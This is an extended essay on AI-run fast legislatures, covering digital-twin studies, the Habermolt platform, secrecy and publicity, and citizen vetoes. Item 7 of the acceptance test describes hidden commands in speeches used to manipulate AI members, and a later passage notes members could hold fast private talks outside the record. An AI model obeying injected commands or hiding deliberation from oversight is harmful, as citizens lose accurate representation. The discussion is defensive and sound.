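The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629. Adding the 500 answers to demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which means the twins were somewhat better at predicting who would favour a thing more than others, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and it was lower still on political questions. Newer base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not change the results much.

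The twins' mistakes were also systematic. The twins were more willing than their humans to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, more favourable to regulating fees, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. An assembly of such twins might pass a health tax that its citizens would have voted down, and it would most often misread the people who already have the least influence.

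Two other studies support this caution. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) built personas from the past answers of people in the LISS survey panel and compared them with the same people's later answers. The personas came closer to the overall spread of opinion but remained limited at predicting individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that a model can have a low average error just by staying close to typical answers. This may be acceptable in opinion polling, but an agent that votes as the average person would does not represent its own citizen.

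### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) used a public website to test what happens when agents deliberate for people who are absent, which surveys can't show. Each agent first interviews its user and saves what it considers worth recording in a plain text memory that it uses in every debate. At intervals the user has chosen, it looks through the open debates, joins those where it judges that it knows enough, and writes a short opinion in each on the user's behalf. The user can also send it to a particular debate, but it interviews them about that topic first.

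Agents can read all the opinions in a debate and propose statements that the group might agree on. Every agent then ranks the statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. The method uses the rankings to compare every pair of statements, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Sometimes the results form a circle, as when nine agents prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. With three statements, the method in effect ignores the narrowest victory, which here is C's over A, so A wins.

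The debates have no rounds. When somebody adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agents move it, and recalculates the winner. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, statements and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them their agent's action that another model rates most likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026 the platform had held 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents produced 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where 1 means nearly the same content. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who sit through one may differ from those who don't. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written without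 the user began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had a substantial memory.

Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a topic was replacing the user's, though similar opinions could also be faithful, because users of one website may really agree.

The interview can distort opinions as well. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. The same parent will express support for the ban if an agent asks about children's mental health, but opposition if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

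Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, over ten debates, with two language models as judges. They wanted statements that agents would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. The platform's own method produced the most representative statements, but the two judges scored them only 2.2 and 1.5 for practicality, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means a direction without specifics. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. They conclude that a designer has to trade representativeness against practicality, since naming who must do what by when will lose some supporters.

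The trade-off is plausible, but the judges disagreed about its size. Each judge compared the statements with a plain baseline on behalf of every agent. In the cases that it decided consistently, one judge preferred the specific statements to the baseline 26 per cent of the time. The other preferred them 87 per cent of the time, nearly as often as it preferred the platform's own statements. If the second judge is right, specific statements lose very little support, but only the users could settle this and they were not asked.

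Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Users who complained often said that the agent had put things too strongly. One changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". This may be partly because the platform instructed agents to open with a clear claim and never hedge. Other users wanted simpler language or a consideration that the agent had left out. Correcting an agent's memory affected only its future opinions, so users had to correct each earlier opinion separately.

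Habermolt's debates decided nothing, and Low and Duys think that people don't check an agent when the outcome won't change anything. Users might be more careful with an agent that could raise their taxes, but they would also have much more to check. If an agent in a fast assembly took part in 6,000 votes a year, a user who spent two minutes on each would need 200 hours. Anyone designing a scheme that relies on users to catch mistakes should therefore assume that users will miss most of them.

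### Thousands of members, few independent views

Large groups can be wise because their members make different mistakes. Suppose 1,001 users all oppose a bill, and each user's agent has a 60 per cent chance of voting against it. If the agents' errors are independent, the majority will almost certainly vote against the bill. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 40 per cent of the time, as a single agent would be.

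Members built on one model are likely to misread things in the same way, because they learned from the same text, were trained by the same company to give acceptable answers, and fill any gap in what they know about a user with the same guess. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information (0.175 away on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of their own humans (0.252 away). The twins' answers also varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

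Survey statisticians have a formula for how much is lost when people in a sample resemble one another, as members of one household do. Applied to the errors of *n* members, where *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two, it gives

independent views = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If *r* is 0.1, a hundred members are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and ten thousand are equivalent to about ten. The equivalent number never exceeds 1 / *r*, however many members join. Nobody has measured *r* for a fast assembly, but as a rough comparison, Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer missed the human average by about as much as the average of ten people would. On that evidence, a government would learn more about public opinion by telephoning fifty citizens than by consulting their twins.

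If the members share a blind spot, running them faster does not help, because a thousand more rounds of argument among them are unlikely to reveal it. Renting models from several suppliers is sensible but may help less than hoped. On Habermolt, some users connected their own agents, presumably built on a wider range of models, but these agents' opinions were just as similar to one another, at 0.747. Low and colleagues take this as a sign that language models in general converge on such topics.

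Emulations of different people should do better than copies of one person, who would share nearly all their mistakes, because different people have had different experiences. But if every emulation ran on the same software, a flaw in how it modelled fear or fatigue, for example, could bias the whole chamber in the same direction, even if its members were based on unrelated people.

### An acceptance test for a new member

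A member should vote only after passing a test designed by someone other than its builder. The examiner compares an AI representative with its user, and an emulation with the person it was copied from. An emulation drawn by lot speaks for the public, so this comparison shows only that the person chosen was copied accurately. There is nobody to compare a composite with, so it should not vote, though it might give useful advice. The pass marks should be published before the test begins.

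1. The user or original has consented, and so has the emulation if there is one. A register confirms that no copy of the same person or agent already holds a seat.

2. The person answers 200 new policy questions, then answers them again two weeks later. The member has to predict the answers clearly better than a model that knows only the person's demographic facts, and better than the party line. Suppose the person repeats 80 per cent of her answers, the member matches 64 per cent and the demographic model 62. The member's score of 0.80 against her own consistency looks good, but its lead is only four questions, which could easily be luck. It fails.

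3. The person and the member separately hear the same debate at human speed, and both vote before and after it. A member that predicts only the person's first opinion cannot deliberate for her.

4. Small groups hold debates with the person present, and similar groups hold them with the member in her place. The human participants, not an AI judge, say how acceptable they find the results. Some of the votes should be close enough for one voice to matter, and in some debates members should replace everyone.

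5. The examiner repeats questions in other words and with the options in a different order. If the member's vote changes, it has to abstain on that subject.

6. Some questions concern matters on which the member has no information about the person. It should admit this instead of guessing. Habermolt's agents had instructions to do so, but the run of identical openings suggests that instructions aren't enough.

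7. Other participants try to manipulate the member by hiding commands in their speeches. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks on AI-assisted deliberation and found reason to build defences against them, including software that detects the commands.

8. The person reads twenty of the member's speeches and strikes out whatever she would not say. This is compulsory, since so few people will do it unprompted. If she changes much, the builder corrects the member and the test starts again with new questions.

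9. Before a group of members takes office together, the examiner compares their answers with those of the people they represent. The members should disagree with one another about as much as those people do, and should be about as accurate for poor, less educated and politically extreme citizens as for everyone else. If their errors go the same way, the whole group fails, even if each member passed alone.

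## Deciding what to publish and when

A member that has passed every test may still argue differently once it knows who will read its words. Political theorists disagree about whether this makes a legislature better. Some favor *publicity*, meaning that the public can see an assembly's proceedings and reasons in a form it can use. Others favor closed sessions, so that members can think aloud and back down without embarrassment. All the evidence comes from human institutions, and the best of it concerns a committee that sets interest rates.

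### The case for open doors

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the classic case for openness in a 1791 essay on political tactics, reprinted in *Works of Jeremy Bentham*, which discusses the British Parliament and France's new National Assembly. He thought members would do their duty more reliably if the public were watching, and that voters couldn't choose sensibly without knowing how their members had behaved. He also argued that an open assembly would hear useful facts from outsiders. He allowed exceptions, such as when openness would help an enemy or hurt an innocent person.

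Bentham expected the objection that most people are poor judges of politics. He divided the public into people who pay no attention, people who adopt the opinions of others, and people who judge from the evidence. The third group is small, but the second group adopts its opinions, so better evidence for a few improves the opinions of many. A fast assembly would strain this arrangement, because even the people who judge for themselves would run out of time to study the evidence and start relying on software for their opinions.

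Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) contains a stricter-sounding test. An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the person taking it could not openly admit the principle behind it. A king who means to break a treaty as soon as it suits him fails this test, because nobody would sign if he announced his intention. But the test applies to principles, so a council could pass it while meeting in private, provided it could announce that it does so and why.

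In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson similarly argue that officials owe citizens public reasons and may keep a secret only if citizens can openly debate whether officials should keep secrets of that kind. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that Thompson supervised, likewise treats secrecy and transparency as complementary practices. On this view, a fast assembly could hold a closed session only under a rule that the public had seen and could change.

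### Philadelphia and Paris

The convention that wrote the United States Constitution sat in Philadelphia for 115 days, from 25 May to 17 September 1787, with sentries at the door. Its members agreed not to repeat outside what anyone had said. They also refused to record individual votes in the minutes, and George Mason of Virginia argued that such a record would make it harder for members to change their minds. James Madison, who took the fullest notes, reportedly said many years later that an open convention would never have agreed on a constitution. His notes were published in 1840, after every delegate had died.

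France's Constituent Assembly, which sat from 1789 to 1791, debated in front of crowded galleries. Spectators cheered and jeered, and lists of deputies who had voted the wrong way circulated in Paris. The political theorist Jon Elster compared the assembly with the Philadelphia convention in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) and related work. He found that the French deputies competed in rhetoric for the galleries, while the Philadelphia debates contained much less posturing and more serious argument.

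However, Elster also found a lot of hard bargaining in Philadelphia. The small states threatened to walk out over their share of seats. Delegates from the Deep South would not join a union that could end the slave trade at once, and the convention protected the trade until 1808. The people who suffered most from that bargain had no representatives at the convention. Elster thinks an audience makes even hypocrites appeal to the common good, and that this hypocrisy does some good because speakers who have claimed to be impartial then have to appear so.

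Two assemblies are a small sample, and they differed in more than whether the public could watch. Paris was in the middle of a revolution, with armed crowds and a bread shortage, so a deputy who feared the gallery may have feared for his life, which an AI representative does not. The comparison is better evidence that intimidation spoils debate than that publicity does.

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), Simone Chambers distinguishes two ways debate can be good. Members can question one another's reasons frankly, and they can offer reasons that would make sense to everyone affected. Meeting in private tends to make members franker, but it also makes it easier to offer reasons that appeal only to the people present. In public, speakers have to address everyone, and may do so with flattery and slogans. Chambers told the political news site IVN that people who deliberate behind closed doors must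 be prepared to give their reasons and justifications.

David Stasavage's *Polarization and Publicity* (2007) uses a formal model to show how open debate can keep a country divided. Suppose two groups of voters disagree about a policy, and their representatives learn privately that it works. If the representatives vote in public, each has an incentive to prove her loyalty by supporting her group's position, whatever she has learned. Her voters know this, so they learn nothing from her vote, and both groups keep their original opinions. If the representatives vote in private, they can act on what they learned, and both groups then learn something from the joint decision. The result depends on voters doubting whose side their representative is on, as people who rent an AI representative from a company might well do.

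Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* (2021) defends closed deliberation in legislatures, as long as mechanisms outside the chamber hold members to account and the participants are chosen in a particular way. The Independent Institute's review quotes his explanation that voters dislike representatives who change position, so politicians stand firm and compromise becomes difficult. When the public sees only the outcome, it can't tell who changed position. Under those conditions, the harbour master in the earlier example would find it easier to drop the sea wall, but her residents would have more trouble learning whether she had fought for it.

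### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. It has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time, and it usually meets eight times a year. From the 1970s its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts.

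The Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts, five years after each meeting, and later extended the rule to new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication would replace real debate with "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could treat the change as a natural experiment, because it surprised the members and had nothing to do with how they had been arguing.

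Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, used it to test a model of members who care about their reputations. Because formal votes were nearly unanimous, they measured dissent by whether members voiced disagreement in the discussion. After 1993, members were less willing to disagree about the current interest rate and about the committee's "bias", its signal of which way the rate might move next. In a column quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008), Meade and Stasavage wrote that transparency had "deadened the debate".

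A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the new rule's effects from those of everything else that changed. *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (Gardner and Woolley, 2017) studied a longer run of transcripts, from 1978 to 2007, and found that the committee's leadership affected its deliberation more than transparency did.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for two opposing effects of publication. It might make members prepare better, since outsiders could catch them being lazy (the *discipline effect*). It might also make them play safe and agree with one another (the *conformity effect*). To measure what each member talked about, the researchers used an algorithm to sort the words of 149 meetings into 40 topics, such as financial markets or fiscal policy. Their main comparison covered 1989 to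 1997 and the 19 members who were serving when the news broke.

They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members report on the economy from notes they have had weeks to prepare. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others react. After the change, discussion in the second part became stiffer. Members spoke 30 per cent more words, but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions.

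Some of this could have had other causes, including the state of the economy. The Federal Reserve also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and this may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members who differed in experience. Outsiders already know how good a veteran is, so a newcomer has more to gain or lose from being watched. In simplified form, their equation was

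measure = member's usual level + meeting's usual level + *a* × experience + *b* × experience × *P*

where *P* is 1 after the change and 0 before it. If publication affected newcomers and veterans equally, *b* would be zero. The last column below uses *b* to compare a newcomer with someone who has 20 more years in the Federal Reserve. All the percentages are relative to the average before the change.

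| Policy discussion | Change for all members | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

Newcomers also kept to fewer topics in the policy discussion and became somewhat less likely to disagree with Greenspan. But in the prepared reports on the economy, they mentioned more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to veterans. Both effects therefore seem to be real, but in different parts of the meeting. A placebo test that set the date of the change to October 1990 found no similar pattern.

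To find out which effect was stronger, the researchers measured influence with a method similar to the one Google used to rank web pages. A member counts as influential if the topics she raises come up later in what other influential members say. Newcomers became more influential after the change. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent relative to that of veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers concluded that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

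That conclusion relies heavily on the influence measure. A newcomer with better figures can change the subject of the next meeting while agreeing with the chairman about what to do. Hansen and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show that monetary policy improved. The evidence on open disagreement is also fragile. The effect on newcomers wasn't statistically significant when the algorithm used 70 topics or when the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's record of who had dissented.

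The committee's members didn't have equal influence before the rule changed, either. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, used transcripts from 1966 to 1990, before the discovery of 1993. According to UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), members disagreed widely in discussion and then presented a united front, and the decision followed the chair's preference much more closely than anyone else's. If an assembly meets in private to encourage dissent, a dominant member may still decide the outcome, but without the public seeing it.

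### Judging members by their votes or by the results

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Andrea Prat, who later co-wrote the Federal Reserve study, worked out when openness does harm. The paper distinguishes between revealing what an expert did and revealing the consequences. The expert in Prat's model wants to look able but doesn't know how able she is. If people see her action before they know its consequences, they judge it by what an able person would probably have done. She then has a reason to ignore her own information and do what people expect.

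In an invented example, a member has to decide whether to warn of a flood, and a flood is coming one time in five. Half the members are able and always read the data correctly. The other half read it correctly 70 per cent of the time. If everyone reports honestly, the able members warn 20 per cent of the time and the less able members 38 per cent, because the less able raise more false alarms. A citizen who sees only the warning should put the chance that the member is able at 34 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a member who stays silent. A member who cares about her reputation will therefore keep quiet even when the data point to a flood.

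Now suppose the citizen waits to see whether the flood comes before judging the member. If the member was right, there is a 59 per cent chance that she is able, whether she warned of a flood or not. If she was wrong, there is no chance. When her data point to a flood, one is more likely than not to come, so an honest warning now gives her the better chance of being judged able. Citizens get a better warning and learn more about their representative.

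Speed makes this problem worse. If evidence about a law takes 150 days to arrive, a member running continuously at 1,000 times human speed waits 411 subjective years for it, but its vote can be public within a second. For months, citizens would have little except votes to judge members by, so a supplier that wanted to keep its customers would have good reason to build cautious, conventional members.

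Hiding votes until the results are in, as Prat's model might seem to favour, would suit some mandates better than others. Constituents who instruct a delegate how to vote need to see at once whether it obeyed. A trustee's constituents care more about whether its judgement was good. They could ask it to file a forecast with each vote, sealed until the evidence arrives. Its reputation would then depend on whether it proved right, as well as on whether it looked sensible at the time.

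### Closed for three hours

At a speed ratio of 1,000, the 115 days of the Philadelphia Convention would take two hours and 46 minutes. Ratification by the required nine states took another nine months, and faster delegates would not have shortened it. A fast assembly could debate in complete secrecy for a morning and publish everything at lunchtime, and citizens would lose very little, since they couldn't have followed the debate live.

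This makes short periods of secrecy much easier to defend than they were in 1787. Whoever imposed secrecy can lift it, but a fast debate remains hard to follow even after the assembly has released every word. An assembly that publishes 72 million words a day could truthfully say it has no secrets, yet most of its citizens would know less about it than Americans in 1788 knew about their draft constitution, which was short enough for newspapers to print in full.

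Members would not speak candidly in a secret morning session if the record were to be published at lunchtime, though. Federal Reserve members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. If emulations are like their originals, they too will speak for the record from the first minute. To speak freely, members would also have to believe that a closed session was really closed. The Federal Reserve's members wrongly believed that no word-for-word record of their meetings survived. Every word of a software member passes through the host's machines, where keeping a copy costs almost nothing, so a sensible member would assume that a copy exists.

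Members may also perform for AI systems. Citizens wouldn't be watching the debates and few people would read the transcripts, but that wouldn't make members more candid. Parties, lobbyists and newspapers would have AI systems search the transcripts within minutes for any half-formed idea that might embarrass a member. Hansen and colleagues' 149 meetings contain about 5.5 million words, recorded over more than 18 years. A chamber running at 1,000 times human speed, with one member always speaking, would produce as many in 37 minutes.

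Members would probably speak differently to impress software that summarizes debates than to impress a crowd. A member who wants to appear in the summaries might repeat one sentence in every speech, because a program that looks for main themes is likely to pick it up. It might also avoid sarcasm and hypotheticals, which are easy to quote out of context. Nobody has measured how AI representatives respond to an audience of software. The reputation models assume a speaker who cares what others think, and a language model might not. Still, its developer trained it to give answers that people approve of, which could have a similar effect.

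The discipline effect might also be weaker than at the Federal Reserve, where part of its value was that busy people spent more of their weeks studying the economy. A fast member can read for three subjective months before a debate while its citizens wait little more than two hours. If it fails to prepare, the cause is less likely to be a busy schedule than boredom, for an emulation, or an operator who wants to save on computing. Requiring operators to allow a minimum preparation time could therefore do as much good as publicity.

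Members who dislike an open record can also hold the real debate elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor whom Hansen and colleagues quote, recalled that the chairman used to visit the other governors in their offices in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Journalists can sometimes notice such visits, but two members running at 1,000 times human speed could have an hour's private conversation in 3.6 seconds, between speeches. A publication rule should therefore cover every message between members, not just the official debate, or the host should block messages outside the sessions.

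### What to publish, and who would read it

| What the assembly publishes | Who would read it | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts at once | AI systems working for parties, newspapers and lobbyists | Finding a suspicious clause or promise | Members perform, and citizens depend on the software |
| Votes with reasons | Constituents and reporters | Checking a member against its mandate | Members can write the reasons to look good |
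| Dissents | Opposition parties and anyone who loses by the decision | Finding the weak points quickly | Useless if nobody dares to dissent |
| Random extracts | Panels of ordinary citizens | Showing how members usually behave | Likely to miss a single bad deal |
| The record after a delay | Evaluators, historians and the members' successors | Comparing arguments with results | Too late to stop anything |

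Publishing votes without reasons would be easy, but readers would learn little from them. The Federal Reserve's nearly unanimous votes, for example, concealed most of its disagreements. Publishing reasons helps more, provided the member records them before the vote, as the mandate requires.

Readers learn the most for the least effort from dissents, because an opponent of a bill has already searched it for faults and has a motive to explain them clearly. But the Federal Reserve evidence suggests that newcomers are most likely to keep quiet when they know outsiders will read the record. The assembly could therefore ask every member for the best argument against the bill, however that member votes. Giving an argument would then not reveal a disloyal opinion, although the arguments would be less sincere.

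Random extracts deserve more attention, because a person can read them without any software. An eight-hour sitting at a speed ratio of 1,000 contains 48,000 passages of ten subjective minutes each. Suppose an official draws 100 of them after the debate, by a method the members can't predict. They come to 150,000 words, which ten citizens could read in an hour each. If members spend 3 per cent of their passages trading favours they shouldn't trade, the chance that at least one turns up is

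1 − 0.97^100 = 95%

A corrupt deal made in a single passage would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of appearing in the extracts, so extracts would reveal bad habits but probably not a well-hidden crime. They should also discourage candour only a little, because a member who tries out a foolish idea has only one chance in 480 of seeing that passage in print. Readers would also need some of the surrounding debate, since members who had spent subjective years together would leave a lot unexplained.

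The length of a delay has to suit the people whose reputations are at stake. If an emulation's mandate ends after four subjective years, it will have finished its work long before a record is published after five calendar years, but the person it was copied from may still live among the voters and care very much about what the record reveals. For an AI representative, the party with a reputation is the supplier, which may have replaced the model several times by then. A delay that ends when the evidence about the law arrives fits Prat's reasoning better than a fixed number of years. It also needs a final date, or the assembly could keep postponing publication by deciding that the evidence was incomplete.

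A fast assembly could divide its meetings as the Bank of England's rate-setting committee did. When Hansen and colleagues described the committee, it met for two days. Members argued freely on the first day and read out prepared statements of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing only the second day's transcripts, after eight years. Members have done their thinking by then, so publication can make them argue more carefully on the second day without inhibiting discussion on the first.

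In a fast assembly, the first stage would be closed and might last an hour. In the second, each member would state its vote, its reasons and the strongest objection it had heard. The assembly would publish this second stage in full the same day, well before the law took effect. Members could not rely on any reason they had given only in the closed stage. The assembly would publish the record of the closed stage when the law's results were known.

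This arrangement would be riskier for a legislature than it is for a central bank. The Bank's committee has one main policy tool and no towns to bargain for. Legislators could agree in the closed stage to protect each other's friends, then present the deal in the open stage as good for everyone, much as Chambers would fear. To guard against this, members of the public sworn to secrecy could read random extracts from the closed stage and publish any that broke the rules. An emergency order or a decision about a hostile state might need to stay closed for longer, but the rule allowing this should be public from the start.

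### Trusting a summary

Most citizens would learn about all of this from an AI summary, so they would have to trust whoever wrote it. They could check the summary completely only by reading what it summarises, and if they had time for that they wouldn't need the summary. In this respect they are like Bentham's borrowers, who rely on other people's judgment. But when people borrow a newspaper's opinion, the reporter has usually read the bill, whereas the owner of an AI summariser may not have read any of the debate.

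Some errors are fairly easy to catch. If each claim in the summary links to the passage behind it, a reader can compare the two. Suppose a summary contains 300 claims and 15 are wrong. Someone who checks 60 at random has a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. One careful person could do this and warn everyone else, so ordinary citizens don't have to.

Omissions are harder to catch because there is no link to check. If a summary doesn't mention that a pension rule will cost widows money, a widow could check every link, find them all accurate, and still not learn about the loss. More summaries may help. If three summarizers each have a 20 per cent chance of leaving the rule out, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If all three use the same model, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent.

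A reader can also check the summary against the losing members' part of the statement of reasons, and see within minutes whether it includes their main objections. This won't reveal a problem that every member has overlooked.

Whoever controls the summarizer also has interests that may bias the summary. An assembly that writes its own will be tempted to present a bargain as a decision made on principle. A citizen's personal assistant may slant the summary to please her. A supplier that built both the members and the summarizer would be reporting on its own product. The assembly should publish one official summary for everyone, naming the organisation that produced it and including the instructions that organisation gave the model. No company that supplies members should be allowed to write the summary.

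## Giving citizens points at which they can stop or change a decision

A citizen who reads an accurate summary and dislikes the assembly's decision needs a way to stop it. Existing democracies offer several, and a fast assembly could borrow most of them. But they were designed for legislatures that pass dozens of laws a year, and they work differently when a legislature can pass thousands.

### Votes, vetoes, expiry, recall and pauses

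In Helm-Burger's proposal, the constituents vote on everything their agents finally agree on. The Swiss use popular votes more sparingly. Once parliament has published a new law, opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, and if they succeed, the whole country votes on it, according to *Direct democracy* on the government website About Switzerland. Parliament changed the rules on civilian service on 26 September 2025, and the government set the vote for 14 June 2026, 261 days later, according to SwissCommunity's *Votes and Elections* (2026). A popular vote can stop a law that most people dislike if somebody notices it in time, but it does little for a small group whose losses the majority is happy to ignore.

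A human chamber with a veto could decide sooner. It would receive each bill with the members' reasons and the dissenters' objections, and would have perhaps thirty days to approve the bill, block it or send it back. Politicians with staff can catch faults that most voters would miss, such as a clause that contradicts an older law. But a chamber that sits 200 days a year and spends a day on each bill can review only 200 bills a year. An assembly running at 1,000 times human speed might send it 6,000, so the designer has to decide what happens to bills the chamber doesn't reach in time. If they pass automatically, nearly 97 per cent of the bills are approved without the chamber reading them. If they are rejected, no more than 200 bills can pass each year and most of the assembly's work is wasted.

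An expiry date does not delay a law from taking effect. The law lapses on that date unless somebody renews it, which suits laws whose faults appear only with experience. The assembly must not renew the laws itself, because its members could spend one subjective minute on each law and still renew 6,000 in six minutes of real time.

Recall lets citizens remove a member instead of a law. Opponents collect signatures, and the constituents then vote on whether the member has broken its mandate. With 100 days for signatures and four months' notice of the vote, a recall takes about 220 days, which is 600 years to a member that runs continuously at 1,000 times human speed. If the assembly runs for an hour a month, the member serves only about ten more subjective months. Citizens can use recall to remove a member that lies or exceeds its powers, but the laws it helped to pass stay in force. A supplier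 might also fill the empty seat with the same model under another name.

Scheduled pauses let citizens comment before the assembly decides. The members debate for an hour, publish a draft and a list of questions they can't settle, and stop for thirty days while citizens reply. An AI system would probably have to condense the replies. Weinberg recommends returning such a digest to the people who took part, so that they can correct it before it reaches the decision-makers. The members then resume their debate and publish which replies changed the draft. Two pauses add sixty days, plus the time for corrections. Citizens can use them to correct a false assumption about how people live while it is still easy to fix. But the members don't have to act on the replies, so pauses alone don't give citizens a veto.

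### Why a final yes or no is weak

A popular vote on a finished proposal may not leave the decision with the voters. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains why with a model in which a *setter* alone decides what goes on the ballot, and voters can only accept the proposal or keep the status quo.

Every possible version of a law can be represented as a point on a line. The present law is at 10. The median voter, who has half the other voters on each side, wants 0. The assembly is the setter and wants −8. Each voter prefers whichever option is closer to what they want.

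The assembly proposes −8. The median voter is 8 steps from that proposal and 10 steps from the present law, so she votes yes. Everyone to her left does too, which gives −8 a majority. It passes even though a majority would have preferred 0, because nobody put 0 on the ballot.

The assembly's gain depends on how bad the present law is. The table assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that a voter who finds both options equally good votes yes.

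| Present law | What the assembly proposes | Distance from what the median voter wants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8, its favourite | 8 |
| 6 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 0 | Nothing, since it would lose | 0 |

Romer and Rosenthal's real example was Oregon, where a school district could raise a certain amount without a vote, calculated from its finances in 1916 plus 6 per cent a year. In many districts this amount was zero, so the district had nothing to fall back on if voters rejected the school board's budget. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, these districts would spend more than districts with a large fallback.

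The same reasoning suggests a problem with letting laws expire. In the 1970s Congress considered a bill requiring federal programmes to seek fresh authorisation at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal argued that this could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain, because few legislators would let an essential programme's funding drop to zero and the agency could demand the budget it wanted. When a fast assembly's law expires, the last version that citizens or a human chamber approved should therefore come back into force. If there is no earlier version, the human chamber should choose a tolerable fallback when the law first passes.

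The agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows exactly what voters will accept, but real setters have to guess, and a human committee has time to draft only a few versions. A fast assembly could draft thousands and test each one on a model of the electorate. Suppose one package in a thousand gives the members what they want and just passes. A committee that tries 20 packages has a 2 per cent chance of finding one, while an assembly that tries 5,000 has a better than 99 per cent chance if its model of the voters is accurate. The digital twins tested so far would predict voters' choices poorly, but the assembly could improve its model after every vote.

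The assembly could also adjust how complicated the package is. The economist Zohal Hessami studied 153 Swiss votes between 1978 and 2010 and found that the yes share first rose with the number of subjects in a proposal and then fell. An assembly seeking approval could add subjects up to the point where the yes share would start to fall.

### Getting there in steps

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an agenda setter who can make several proposals in turn is even more powerful. One of its examples has four possible laws, W, X, Y and Z, of which Z is the present law. Three voters are enough for the example to work.

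| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

In each of three rounds, the setter proposes a replacement, and the winning law goes forward to the next round. She proposes Y, then X, then W, and each wins by two votes to one. The voters end up with W, although all three would rather have kept Z.

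The voters can't avoid W by looking ahead. In the first round, they can see that accepting Y will lead to W. But if they reject Y, the setter still has two rounds left, enough to move them from Z to Y and then from Y to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y.

A setter with enough rounds gets her favourite law if, wherever she starts, she can find an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that she always can when proposals may include money to share out, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports some evidence from real groups that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a committee's decision.

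If citizens vote in every round, three rounds could take a year. Members voting among themselves at 1,000 times human speed could hold three five-minute votes in less than a second. A fast assembly therefore needs protection from its own chair as well as from voters' lack of choice. Rotating the chair may not be enough, since Ali and colleagues cite models in which changing proposers still produces one-sided outcomes. A deadline helps a chair who sets the agenda, while unlimited chances to reopen the question severely constrain her. A chair who sets a deadline for debate should therefore have to explain why.

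### Putting something else on the ballot

In the example with the median voter at 0, adding 0 to the ballot solves the problem. Since 1987, Swiss voters have been able to approve both a citizens' proposal and parliament's counter-proposal, and to indicate which they prefer if both pass, according to About Switzerland's *The way to modern direct democracy in Switzerland*. With −8 and 0 both on such a ballot, a majority prefers each to the present law, and 0 wins because a majority prefers it to −8.

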